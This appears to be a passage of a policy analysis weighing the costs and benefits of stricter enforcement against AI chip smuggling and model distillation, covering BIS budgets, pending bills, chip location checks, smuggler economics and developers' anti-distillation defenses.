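Moonshot has also made some effort to limit misuse. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

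| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3 and left a model still more than twice as successful as K3. One advantage of removing training data over teaching a model to refuse is that a user can't restore the missing skill just by rephrasing a request. But the released model's score and the December tests suggest the cuts did little to keep the skill out of reach of capable attackers.

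The claim that these models have weak safeguards is mostly right, but distillation is probably not the main cause. The tests compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, and the two groups differ in much more than distillation. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models as a group did worst in a comparison of how safely models behave as agents. A better test would compare heavily distilled open-weight models with open-weight models from similar labs that were not heavily distilled.

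Even if Moonshot stopped distilling other developers' models, users could still remove the safeguards from its own. For misuse, as for cyberattacks, the analyst should therefore count only the added harm from distillation making capable models available months earlier, rather than all the harm that models without safeguards could cause.

For biological weapons, the evidence covers only a very early step toward harm. Refusal rates measure how often a model declines to answer sensitive questions. They don't measure whether its answers are correct or hard to find elsewhere, or whether the people who receive them have the materials, skill and intention needed to cause harm.

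### Putting a number on the harm

The most direct method is expected damage, which is the change in the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. Official estimates of cyber losses give a sense of the cost:

- The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, most of it from fraud.
- The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016.
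- A White House assessment put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, at more than $10 billion.

A single $100 billion event would cost about ten times as much as NotPetya and about as much as the high estimate of all the damage hackers did to the United States in 2016. This is a severe scenario, but a 2020 CISA review included scenarios costing up to $1 trillion.

The chance of such an event is much harder to support with evidence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone uses a freely available model to cause $100 billion in damage, and each extra month of notice lets defenders cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Two months of notice would cut it by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $200 million a year. The value is $600 million a year if distillation saves Chinese labs six months, and zero if it saves them no time. The 1 percent is invented,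 and these estimates rise or fall in proportion to it.

For military harms, an analyst can instead estimate the cost of offsetting them. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception, ways to defeat Chinese sensors, and more resilient systems. Suppose offsetting one year of Chinese progress in military AI takes $6 billion of such equipment. If copying moves that progress forward by two months, the United States needs $1 billion more equipment at any given time.

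That is a one-time cost, equivalent to $70 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate, as long as China's gain doesn't compound. The United States might buy much of the equipment anyway because of China's ships and missiles, and that part of the cost isn't due to copying. If the equipment fully offsets the harm, its cost is an upper limit on the loss, because a sensible government would buy the equipment rather than accept a larger harm. An analyst should not add the expected damage from the same harm, since that would count it twice.

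Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the chance. The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends it when an agency can't put a value on an important benefit. The analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and readers judge whether that is plausible:

Required cut in yearly chance = annual cost of the measure ÷ damage from the event

A measure that costs $500 million a year, set against a $100 billion event, has to cut the yearly chance by 0.005, or half a percentage point. It then pays for itself on this ground alone. The answer depends heavily on the size of the event:

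| Damage from one event | Required cut in yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |

A cut of half a percentage point may be a large part of the risk. If the chance of a $100 billion event is 2 percent a year, the measure has to remove a quarter of it. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the measure has to remove all of it, and if the chance is any lower, the measure can't pay for itself by reducing this risk alone. In the example above, where the starting chance is 1 percent, stopping distillation completely would cut the chance by only 0.2 points if this delayed Chinese labs by two months. The starting chance would have to be 2.5 percent for the reduction to be worth $500 million.

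If the measure also prevents $300 million a year in commercial losses, its security benefits have to cover only the other $200 million, which takes a cut of 0.2 points. Reducing everyday cybercrime could also provide the benefit. The $500 million needed is between 0.5 and 0.9 percent of annual losses in the Council of Economic Advisers' range. A claim that enforcement would reduce ordinary cyber losses by 1 percent is easier to check than a claim about a disaster that has never happened.

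### How rare disasters take over the average

Expected damage has a serious weakness when some of the possible harms are enormous. Here is an invented example of the yearly harm from a dangerous technology:

| Damage from one event | Chance per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40% | $0.4 billion |
| $10 billion | 5% | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
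| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion |

Expected losses total $11.4 billion a year, 88 percent of which comes from the last row. In more than half of all years, none of these events would happen. If the annual probability in the last row were 0.01 percent, the total would be $2.4 billion, and if it were 1 percent, $101.4 billion. Nobody can tell from experience which of these probabilities is right, because even at 0.1 percent a year, there is a 99 percent chance that a decade will pass without the event.

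This makes the method easy to abuse. An advocate who wants a large number can add a bigger catastrophe or raise an estimate tenfold, and events will almost never prove the advocate wrong. Advocates can justify almost any policy this way, including policies that contradict each other. Leaving out the last row because it is speculative is the opposite mistake, since it treats the chance as zero. If anything, the average understates how bad a catastrophe would be, because a country can absorb a hundred $1 billion losses more easily than one $100 billion loss.

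A fair report gives the total with and without the largest event and explains who chose that event's probability and why. It also gives the amount by which enforcement would change the total. If enforcement removes only 2 percent of the $11.4 billion, its benefit is $228 million. Independent forecasters are a better source for the probability than the companies or agencies that would benefit from the policy. An analyst who counts unlikely disasters that a measure might prevent should also count those it might cause.

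### Whether controls make war more likely

The most important of those is war. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that states become more willing to fight when they expect to lose access to vital trade, as Japan did before it attacked the United States in 1941. Some critics apply this argument to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China can't buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories. Controls could also push Beijing to retaliate in ways that escalate.

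Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a close race would pressure companies and governments to cut corners on safety, and that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a lead, and its argument concerns AI safety more than Taiwan. *Silicon Twist*, an older CSET study, warned that restricting the Chinese military's access to AI chips had potentially serious limitations and could be counterproductive.

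Nobody has measured how chip controls affect the risk of war, but a break-even calculation shows that even a very small effect would matter. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce US GDP by 6.7 percent in its first year, or about $2 trillion. If a measure raised the yearly chance of that war by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000, the expected cost would be $500 million, which would cancel the benefit of cutting the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point. If the measure instead lowered the chance of war by the same amount, for instance by weakening China's military, the total benefit would double to $1 billion.

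Most of this risk, in either direction, probably comes from having the controls at all. Beijing already knows that Washington wants to keep advanced chips from it, so hiring more investigators to catch smugglers changes the risk very little. Cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to chips worldwide, or sanctioning China's leading AI labs, could change it much more.

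## Counting the costs of enforcement

The government's own spending is the easiest enforcement cost to count. Companies and their customers also bear costs, which are probably larger and mostly don't appear in any budget. An analyst must count both to estimate C(*e*), the extra annual cost of enforcing more strictly than today.

### What the government spends

BIS had $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. It has asked for $450 million for 2027. The head of the bureau, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress how much of this would go to the enforcement unit:

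| Enforcement unit | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

C(*e*) should include only the increase, which is $179 million a year for 370 positions, or about $484,000 each. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff, which is almost the same average. The other 57 positions are for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Some of the money probably pays for equipment and training that the bureau won't need to buy every year. Kessler also wants $11.7 million for 38 engineers and other technical staff to support investigations, which brings the increase to about $191 million.

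AI chips account for only part of that cost. BIS polices hundreds of technologies that might reach Russia, Iran or North Korea as well as China, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). If AI chips take up half of the new staff's time, the chips' share of the cost is about $95 million a year.

Congress may also provide less than BIS wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $303 million. A House committee backed the full amount, $112 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but the bureau received an increase of $44 million. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but the bill was still a committee draft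 on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

Nobody has worked out how large the bureau should be. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan even as its funding roughly doubled and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. Kessler says the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". A tenfold increase in the unit's size would require about 3,000 positions and, at its current cost per position, $1.2 billion a year.

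Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The fines might well raise enough money. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and then reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. But a fine on an American company transfers money from its shareholders to the Treasury, which improves the federal budget without offsetting any of the enforcement cost to the country. A fine on a foreign company is a national gain, but these gains have been smaller so far. Bosch, a German company, agreed to pay $36 million. None of the settlements Kessler listed involved AI chips.

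Rewards to American whistleblowers are also mostly transfers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a reward program for people who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The cost to the country is the staff time spent checking tips, including false ones.

BIS's $191 million budget is only part of the public cost, because it also leaves out the Justice Department's prosecutors, customs inspections, intelligence work and the courts. To estimate the rest, an analyst would have to ask each agency how much time it spends on chip and distillation cases.

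### Three bills and their official costs

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated what three of the relevant bills would cost the government. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) covers a bill to make exporters add safeguards against diversion, such as audits or location trackers. *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers the bill to identify and sanction distillers. *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* covers H.R. 7003, which would let BIS hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules.

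| Bill | Cost, 2026–2031 | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3447 | $12 million | Ten staff at $240,000 a year each |
| H.R. 8283 | $35 million | Five staff, reports and online platforms for sharing threat information |
| H.R. 7003 | $45 million | Up to 25 experts at about $390,000 a year each |

Together the bills would cost $92 million, or about $19 million a year once the experts are in place. The annual cost equals 8 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. The funding depends on later appropriations, so if Congress passes the bills without adding money, BIS would have to take the staff from other work.

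The scores measure the effect on the federal budget, but most of the cost of these bills would fall elsewhere. CBO considers private costs only to see whether a new legal duty, or "mandate", would cost companies more than $214 million in a year. It expects both the Chip Security Act and the Model Theft Act to stay below that threshold. But it doesn't treat the conditions of an export license as mandates, because exporters have no right to a license. The location trackers and audits are such conditions, so the main private cost of the Chip Security Act is missing from both the $12 million and the comparison with $214 million. The only duty CBO tested was that companies which don't need a license must hand over information on request.

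For H.R. 8283, CBO considered the income that Americans would lose because they could no longer deal with sanctioned companies. It expects the loss to be small because the sanctions would affect few people or entities. That seems right if the government sanctions only small resellers, but Alibaba is also among the accused. Sanctions on a company of that size could affect American investors, suppliers and online merchants, so the loss might not be small even if there are few targets.

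The Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, and by July lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The defense bill text released on December 8 requires businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

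The defense bill would also change the export rules themselves. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Another part, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. An analyst should estimate the costs of these provisions separately from those of the tracking requirement.

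The other two bills have made less progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved both on April 22, H.R. 7003 by 42 votes to 2 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). H.R. 7003 does not seem to have moved since. H.R. 8283 had apparently not passed by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

A newer, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Voluntary standards would cost companies less than sanctions, though developers that follow them would still have to pay for the defenses.

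### What exporters pay

An exporter has to find out who owns the buyer, check where the chips will go and, if necessary, apply for a license and wait for a decision. BIS has estimated in its rules that filling in an application takes about half an hour. The investigation beforehand can take lawyers and compliance staff much longer, especially under the remote-access rule, since the buyer may be a data center whose customers have parent companies in China.

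Waiting for an export license can cost more than applying for one. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, BIS's licensing division has 218 employees for more than 30,000 applications a year, or about 140 per employee. Suppose a $300 million shipment of servers waits three months for approval. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, the delay costs $7.5 million, plus whatever the buyer would have earned by running the servers. Public spending on more licensing staff would reduce this private cost of enforcement.

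Strict enforcement can also make companies refuse lawful business. A seller that can't tell whether a Malaysian buyer is honest may give up the sale rather than risk a large penalty. If American companies turn down $1 billion of lawful sales a year and would have earned 30 percent on them, they lose $300 million in profit. This unreported loss is more than BIS's whole planned increase.

### Location checks on chips

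A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there.

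Supporters say this would be a light burden because most of the hardware already exists. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who supports the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products. That December, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location in a similar way. Most of the remaining cost would come from running the servers, keeping records and investigating chips that fail to respond.

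The cost per chip is probably low compared with the chip's price, which is in the tens of thousands of dollars. If sellers ship 5 million covered chips a year, even a total cost of $214 million, the threshold CBO uses for mandates, comes to about $43 a chip. Regular on-site, in-person audits would cost far more, but the committee's version of the bill lets BIS choose among several methods.

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In the 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a secret access point or an off switch into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. His argument is much stronger against mandatory kill switches than against the location check just described, which need not be able to switch a chip off. It still has some force against location checks, because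 hackers would be tempted to attack any software with privileged access to millions of chips, and a buyer may not want a seller or a foreign government to know where its computers are.

The worry about trust has already come up in China. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing had its own reasons for discouraging purchases of American chips, so the episode doesn't show that ordinary buyers would stop buying them.

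Lost trust could nonetheless be the largest cost of location checks. If the checks drove away 1 percent of $100 billion in annual foreign sales, Nvidia would lose $750 million a year in gross profit at a 75 percent margin. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia would lose little because it could sell most of those chips to other buyers. The cost would rise once buyers had good alternatives, and an estimate based only on the present shortage would miss that increase.

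### What developers pay to stop distillation

Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, hiding the model's reasoning, and blocking suspicious accounts, but each of these measures also affects honest customers.

Since 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. At an assumed $2 per check, verifying 10 million accounts would cost $20 million. Customers who give up or refuse to verify are a bigger concern. In the earlier example, American developers had $100 billion in sales at a 50 percent margin, so losing customers who account for 0.2 percent of sales would cost them $100 million a year in profit. The national loss would be smaller if those customers moved to another American developer with looser checks, although distillers would probably go there too.

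Hiding a model's reasoning costs almost nothing, but it makes the product less useful. A programmer who can read the full reasoning can see where an answer went wrong. When Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in 2025, developers complained that they could no longer diagnose errors properly. Hidden reasoning also gives outside researchers less to study. Only part of these losses belongs in C(*e*), because developers have other reasons to hide the reasoning. OpenAI cited user experience as well as competition when it introduced o1 in 2024.

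A developer can go further and alter the text itself so that a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposes doing this by changing the probabilities with which the model picks each token, to favor wording that harms a student's training. A larger change protects the model better but makes its answers less accurate. Paying customers bear that loss on every request, even though very few of them are distillers.

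The same imbalance makes it hard to block accounts fairly. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, roughly the number that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign. A detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags a small share of everyone else:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Distillers blocked | Honest users blocked | Honest share of all blocked accounts |
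|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22,500 | 49,875 | 69% |
| 0.05% | 22,500 | 4,988 | 18% |

A detector that correctly clears 99.5 percent of honest accounts would thus block more than twice as many honest users as distillers. If each honest user loses $1,000 in work and time before getting the account back, the wrongful blocks in the first row cost about $50 million and those in the second about $5 million. Manual review would reduce errors but requires staff. Researchers who send thousands of similar prompts to test a model's safety are especially likely to look like distillers.

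A clear definition of a distillation attack would help. Johnson notes that the AI Cyber Defense Act would require NIST to first distinguish these attacks from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. Without a definition, each developer has to decide for itself what counts as an attack, and a user blocked by one company can't easily tell whether the next will do the same.

Refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies also costs developers revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If it gave up $300 million in revenue at a 50 percent margin, it lost $150 million in profit. That loss comes from the restriction itself and is separate from the cost of enforcing it, which includes checking identities and blocking accounts to keep those firms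 from coming back.

### Forgone chip sales

Nvidia's losses on the H20, a chip it designed to comply with earlier controls on sales to China, show what a change in the rules can cost a company. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to keep selling the chip there. In its results for the quarter ending that month, Nvidia reported:

- a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use
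- $2.5 billion in H20 sales that it had been unable to deliver
- an expected loss of about $8 billion in H20 sales in the following quarter

These add up to $15 billion, but that total counts some chips twice. If Nvidia had already made a chip and could have sold it for $10,000, its loss is $10,000. That already includes the money spent making the chip, so adding the written-off production cost would count that money again. Nvidia also avoided some costs on chips it had not yet made, so its loss over the two quarters was probably below $10.5 billion.

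Nvidia recovered some of the loss in the next quarter, when it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its earlier charge. The US government then agreed to license the chip, but the Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Sales that Nvidia lost because of Chinese policy aren't a cost of US controls or of enforcing them.

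The rest of the H20 loss is a cost of the control itself. Enforcement reduces Nvidia's sales only when it prevents sales to smugglers or leads Nvidia to turn away lawful buyers.

Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else while supply is short. The loss is then the difference between the profit Nvidia would have made in China and the profit it makes elsewhere. Suppose China would have bought $10 billion worth of chips that cost $4 billion to make, for a profit of $6 billion. If other customers take all of them at a 10 percent discount, Nvidia loses $1 billion. If they take only 70 percent at that discount and Nvidia doesn't make the rest, it loses $2.5 billion.

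The reply is stronger for some chips than for others. Nvidia couldn't easily sell finished H20s outside China, because customers elsewhere could buy better chips. If the chips haven't been made yet, a factory can use the capacity for another product, provided both need the same scarce parts. Nvidia disputed this in September 2025, saying that H20 sales did not reduce its ability to supply other products. The reply also applies only while the shortage lasts. If Chinese developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips by the time it ends, Nvidia may not win them back even if Washington lifts the controls.

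### What happened to American suppliers

The best evidence on suppliers comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses supply-chain data to match Chinese companies targeted by US export controls with their American suppliers, then compares those suppliers with similar companies before and after the controls.

The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the suppliers together lost $130 billion. Bank lending to the suppliers, their profitability and their employment also declined.

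Crosignani and colleagues report two other results that matter more for enforcement. American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, which suggests that controls can discourage lawful trade. There was also no evidence that suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries, which seriously weakens the claim that they can simply sell controlled goods to other buyers.

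But the study covers many kinds of products, few of which were as scarce as AI chips are now. A company that makes an ordinary component may have struggled to find new customers, whereas Nvidia has had buyers waiting. So the result is a better guide to what controls cost in normal times than to what a forgone AI chip sale costs today.

The $130 billion is also a lump sum, equivalent to $13 billion a year at a 10 percent discount rate, and it comes from many separate control decisions. Most of it is the cost of imposing controls. The study doesn't isolate the part that varies with enforcement, which is the lawful trade that suppliers abandon because they fear penalties.

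The findings apply more directly to penalties for distillation. If BIS adds a lab to the Entity List for distilling American models, it is enforcing a rule against distillation, so any lawful sales that Americans lose as a result belong in C(*e*). Those extra losses may be modest when the listed company is an AI developer, because it already can't buy the best chips freely. They would be larger for a company like Alibaba, which buys many other things.

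### Whether lost sales reduce research

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so losing the Chinese market could weaken the next generation of American chips. In *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020), written for the American chip industry's trade association, the Boston Consulting Group estimated that US companies would lose 37 percent of their revenue and 18 percentage points of global market share under a complete ban on sales to China.

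ITIF's newer *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that if the two countries' chip industries separated completely, American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. The cut equals 18 cents per dollar of lost sales, close to the share of revenue that American chip companies normally spend on research. ITIF therefore seems to have assumed that research falls roughly in line with sales.

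The present controls leave most of the chip trade with China legal, so neither scenario resembles them. In its fiscal year 2025, Nvidia's sales to customers in China, including Hong Kong, were $17.1 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue. If it had lost all of those sales and cut research spending in proportion, it would have spent $1.7 billion less on research.

Nvidia's actual research spending rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2023, when the first broad controls took effect, to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025. The AI boom explains most of the increase, which might have been larger without the controls. But a company with strong demand and plenty of cash has little reason to cancel a profitable project because it lost one market. The models are more convincing for smaller companies that depend on China and can't borrow easily, which fits the drop in bank lending that Crosignani and colleagues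 found.

### Faster growth of Chinese chipmakers

When Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they buy more from Chinese suppliers, which gives those suppliers money and practice. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and he called the controls a failure. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

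Huang had an interest in selling to China, and Cambricon grew from a very small base. Beijing has also supported domestic chips for years and restricted imports of American ones, so Chinese chipmakers would have grown without the controls, though probably more slowly.

Tougher enforcement adds to this cost because smuggled Nvidia chips compete with Chinese ones, and a buyer who can't get them may turn to Huawei. The harm to the United States comes later, if the added sales help Huawei compete with Nvidia in other countries. Suppose stricter enforcement brings that competition forward by one year, and that American companies lose $5 billion in profit in that year, a decade from now. The loss is worth $2.5 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate, or $3.7 billion at 3 percent. Both the $5 billion and the one year are guesses, and no published estimate supports either.

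### Retaliation

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals, especially rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

The clearest link between chip policy and retaliation is from December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after the US announced new chip restrictions. A month earlier, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion. If stricter enforcement raised the chance of such a ban by 5 percentage points a year, the expected loss would be $170 million a year, nearly as much as BIS's planned increase in enforcement spending.

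China's restrictions on rare earths caused wider alarm in 2025, but only some of the resulting losses relate to chips. In April China required export licenses for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of rare-earth magnets. An analyst should count that shutdown as a cost of the tariffs.

The events of that autumn are more relevant. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. On October 9, China announced much broader controls, under which even foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The two governments agreed to suspend both measures after their presidents met at the end of the month.

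Other disputes were under way at the time, so the Affiliates Rule may not have been the main cause. Even so, the episode is a reason not to assume that China won't react to enforcement because it has already accepted the controls. The rule closed a loophole in existing restrictions, and the United States suspended it as part of the settlement. Prosecuting individual smugglers is much less likely to provoke such a response, since it doesn't suddenly restrict thousands of Chinese companies.

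China could also withhold AI technology. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim is to prevent misuse, so the proposal may not be mainly retaliation.

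As drafted, these controls would cost the United States little, because American companies mostly use Chinese models that are already public or available through an API. A ban on future open-weight releases would cost more, both for American companies that build on those models and for the cloud providers that host them. OpenAI and Anthropic would win back some customers, and their extra profit would offset part of the national loss.

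## Estimating how much loss enforcement prevents

The benefit of enforcement is the loss it prevents, which is L(0) − L(*e*) in the formula for net benefit. The amount of activity it stops can be a poor measure of this benefit. A developer that blocks 10 million exchanges prevents no loss if the rival gets equally good data elsewhere the next day, or if the data would not have improved the rival's model. So an analyst has to estimate how offenders respond to enforcement as well as how many of their attempts fail.

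### When smuggling pays

In Becker's economics of crime, an offender weighs gains against costs like anyone else. Breaking a rule pays as long as:

G > *p* × F + *c*

*G* is the gain from breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of getting caught and punished, and *F* is the penalty in money, including what the offender would pay to avoid prison. *c* is the added expense of breaking the rule, such as the cost of false paperwork.

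A smuggler who paid Nvidia's price for China could sell an H200 server on the black market for about $330,000, a markup of about $110,000. Suppose shell companies, freight and middlemen cost $40,000, leaving a profit of $70,000. If officials seize the server before the buyer pays, the smuggler loses the $330,000 sale. With no other penalty, smuggling is profitable on average until officials seize about 21 percent of shipments (70 ÷ 330).

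Fines can lower that threshold. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. The maximum penalty would add $660,000 to F and make smuggling unprofitable at a 7 percent chance of punishment, but a shell company in Hong Kong is unlikely to pay it.

Actual seizure rates seem to be far below 21 percent. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department reported seizing more than $50 million in chips and cash. That was a heavy loss for a network accused of handling $160 million worth of chips, but only about 0.5 percent of the roughly $11 billion that smuggled chips brought in over 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Some seizures never become public, but total seizures would have to be more than 40 times as large to reach 21 percent. Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate is not comparable, because it includes diversion that journalists uncovered after the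 smugglers had collected their money.

Prison is a bigger threat to people US courts can reach. A Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in the Gatekeeper case faced up to ten years. Suppose an organizer clears $7 million a year from 100 servers and would give up $20 million to avoid such a sentence. The business is still worth running unless the chance of conviction exceeds 35 percent a year. For an organizer who never leaves China, that chance is close to zero.

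According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), the estimated profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. This is good evidence that smugglers can afford to spend a lot on concealment, but weaker evidence that a larger budget would stop them, because smugglers weigh their profits against their own expected penalty, not against BIS's budget.

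Seizures also push up the black-market price, which restores part of the gain. Suppose competition keeps the price close to smugglers' costs, and each server costs $260,000 to buy and move. To break even, smugglers must charge about $263,000 per delivered server if officials seize 1 percent of shipments, and $289,000 if they seize 10 percent. If Chinese buyers spend the same total as before, a tenfold rise in the seizure rate means only about 9 percent fewer servers arrive.

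### When copying pays

According to Just Security, distilling American models offers a lab "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". The second claim is easy to defend, since BIS had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026.

Suppose copying is worth $100 million to a lab and costs it $10 million in tokens and false accounts. If sanctions would cost the lab $300 million, a 30 percent chance of sanctions is enough to make copying unprofitable. A company like Alibaba might lose $3 billion from sanctions, so a 3 percent chance would be enough.

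The threat of sanctions deters copying only to the extent that copying makes sanctions more likely. Suppose a lab sees a 40 percent chance of sanctions if it copies and a 35 percent chance if it stops, because the US government also objects to its military ties. Copying then adds only 5 percentage points, or $15 million in expected penalties, so the lab keeps copying. This is a good argument for Just Security's proposal to state clearly what a company must do to have sanctions lifted.

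A penalty also can't deter a company already subject to it. BIS put Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for its role in China's military modernization. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that it later distilled American models. If so, a listed company can still get access to those models. The case doesn't show how other labs would react to being listed for distillation, because Z.AI was listed for a different reason.

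The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would increase the expected penalty. It would let the president impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's US assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. The bill also covers businesses that supply fraudulent accounts, so it could raise a lab's expenses even if the lab escapes punishment. IAPS points out that the government would have to assess offenders only once a year for three years, which may be too slow given how fast models develop. A lab could copy a model and release its own before the next assessment. Companies can also reduce the expected penalty by evading restrictions. Just Security cites a finding by the risk intelligence firm Kharon that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

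### What the developers' defenses have achieved

Developers can make distillation less profitable without punishing anyone, by reducing what distillers get for their money. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

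The result therefore covers only the model's step-by-step reasoning, and distillers can still collect ordinary answers. It also depends on Anthropic recognizing the extraction, since reasoning that leaks unnoticed isn't counted. A 90 percent cut leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99 percent cut, so the range is wider than it looks. The figure also doesn't measure what the distillers obtained from other companies or how much worse their models became.

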